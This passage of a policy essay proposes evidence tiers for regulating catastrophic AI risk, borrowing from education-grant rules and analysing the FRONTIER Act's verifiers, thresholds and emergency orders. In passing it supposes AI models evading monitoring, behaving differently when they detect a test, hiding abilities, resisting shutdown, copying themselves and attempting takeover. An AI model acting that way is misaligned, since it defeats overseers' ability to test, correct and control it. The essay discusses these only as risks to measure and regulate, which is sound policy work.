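Many people in education treat ESSA's requirement to keep examining lowest-tier programs as a formality. The argued tier could become one too, with every company filing the same vague paragraph each year. Naming the required observations in advance would help prevent this. For the takeover claim, a developer might have to report each time a model evaded its monitoring, and how many attempts the monitoring caught. An agency official would also need a deadline, perhaps two years, to commission a test of the weakest step in the argument or explain publicly why none is possible.

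Casper and colleagues also suggest letting courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. A careless filing would then count against the company in court. But companies might respond by writing as little as possible, so the rule would have to specify what they must record.

The argued tier also needs an entry test, because anyone can imagine a disaster. Requiring a mechanism, an estimated loss and observations that would count against the claim should keep out most idle speculation. An agency with a small staff might still need to cap the number of open claims, as OMB does with priority questions, although officials could fill the available places with easy claims.

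In education, a single favorable study can outweigh a string of failures. With AI risk, people on both sides can cherry-pick results. If a harmless model goes through 40 independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is about 87 percent, and an advocate could cite that alarm alone. If a test catches a dangerous ability only half the time, and its runs are independent, the chance that it misses the ability three times in a row is one in eight. A developer could present those three clean results as proof of safety.

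The remedy is to weigh all the tests together, as Family First requires, and to make developers register each test before running it. The FRONTIER Act would go partway by requiring developers to publish the results of every catastrophic-risk assessment they carry out under their own frameworks, but those frameworks would determine which assessments they carry out. A grader should also treat clean results cautiously. A school trial that finds no effect usually means the program does little, whereas a clean safety test may only mean that the test was weak or that the model behaved differently because it detected the test.

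Most evaluations of the first i3 grants took six years. Developers replace their models far more often, so a model could be gone before its grade arrives. The FRONTIER Act addresses this with private verifiers, who would report at least every six months and within seven days of finding that an earlier favorable assessment no longer holds. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that competition would keep verifiers quick because developers don't want to hire slow ones.

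Competition could also make verifiers lenient, because each developer chooses its own. The bill would have the Commerce Department set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke a verifier's license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe. The bill would not prevent a shortage of verifiers. The duty to hire one would begin only a year after the department licenses the first verifier with room for a client, so it would never start if the department licensed none. Staff cuts at the Institute of Education Sciences show how an administration could keep the duty from starting without repealing the law.

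A default could protect the lighter duties from this kind of delay. If reviewers did not grade a claim within 60 days, it would enter the argued tier and the reporting duty would begin, much as a drug trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA stops it. The default should not extend to safeguards or limits, because people could then shut down a competitor's product by filing claims faster than reviewers could read them.

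The definitions in a tiered standard can stay frozen for years. Congress has not changed ESSA's tiers since 2015. At a December 2026 panel, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state AI rules by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The FRONTIER Act would have officials review the rules for safety frameworks every year and the size thresholds every two years.

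But those officials could only raise the thresholds. The bill directs them to consider advances in efficiency, which let developers build equally capable models with less computing. If a future developer matched today's most capable models with a tenth of the computing, it could fall below the 10²⁶ line, and officials would have to ask Congress to cover it. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that such thresholds had no solid evidence behind them.

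Letting officials tighten or loosen a definition would solve that problem but would make it easier for an administration to weaken the rules, as the Education Department did with its 2025 grant competitions. Congress could reasonably write the four tiers and the minimum duty for each, and let the agency update the tests and thresholds after public comment. Each definition should stay in force until a new one replaces it, so that missing a deadline doesn't remove the duty.

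Whether the duties themselves work is also an open question. The grant tiers were designed to judge programs, so they could also be applied to an audit requirement. A randomized trial would be weak because only a handful of companies would count as very large developers, the same problem as in a trial with four schools. The agency could still compare how many problems audited and unaudited companies find, or start audits at different companies at different times, and treat the results as suggestive.

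### Risks that no trial can reach

The most serious objection is to the design itself, because catastrophes cannot be studied in controlled trials. For a risk with no precedent, the event that would move it into the observed tier is the same event the rules are supposed to prevent. The gravest risks would therefore stay in the lowest tier, under the lightest duties, while companies faced strict limits over minor breaches. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which a scheme based on observed harm would have graded as safe through the nine successful launches before it exploded.

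The objection is stronger if the possible loss is $10 trillion instead of $100 billion, because every measure in the table then pays for itself at a hundredth of the earlier probability. Binding limits would be worth their $10 billion cost at a 0.2 percent chance of that loss. Christiano estimates a far higher chance, yet the argued tier would allow nothing stricter than reporting.

One reply is that even the lowest tier can impose duties, and that these are more useful than they seem. Reports on warning signs take little effort, and they are how a claim supported only by argument comes to be tested by experiment. Researchers cannot stage an unprecedented event like a takeover, but they can test smaller parts of it, including whether a model hides its abilities, resists shutdown or copies itself when given the chance. A law could specify in advance that certain results would automatically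 move the claim to a higher tier, as if-then commitments do, so that Congress wouldn't need to reopen the argument each time.

This reply works well for dangers that build up gradually but poorly for those that arrive without warning. A model capable of a takeover might be able to pass the tests too. Time is also a problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for verifiers, and the first verifier's work could become mandatory a year after that verifier was licensed. If officials used all 180 days, the work could not become mandatory until at least 18 months after the bill became law, which is half of Christiano's three years.

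Without a ceiling on duties for argued risks, an agency could justify any measure against any danger, however far-fetched, by imagining a large enough loss. A company's lawyers would rightly ask why the agency had chosen one speculative disaster over another. Evidence tiers are useful partly because they prevent this, and the courts' refusal to let the EPA act on "hunches or wild guesses" serves the same purpose.

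A compromise would keep the ceiling for permanent duties and add a temporary power for argued risks, modeled on the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders. The bill's own orders would probably not cover a general claim like Christiano's, because each order has to identify a particular developer and model and describe the conduct that creates the risk, and the danger must be "present or impending". The bill would also make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

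The exercise could lower that bar by one step. If a model showed a warning sign named in advance, the agency could pause its next stage of training or release for 45 days while an outside team repeated the test. If the team found nothing, the pause would end. If it confirmed the sign, the claim would move up a tier and safeguards could follow. A false alarm would delay a company by six weeks, a real cost in a competitive industry but far less than $10 billion.

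Congress would have to write these duties into the statute. An agency that could choose whether to use the lowest tier might never use it, especially while the 2025 executive order on science discourages reliance on unlikely scenarios.
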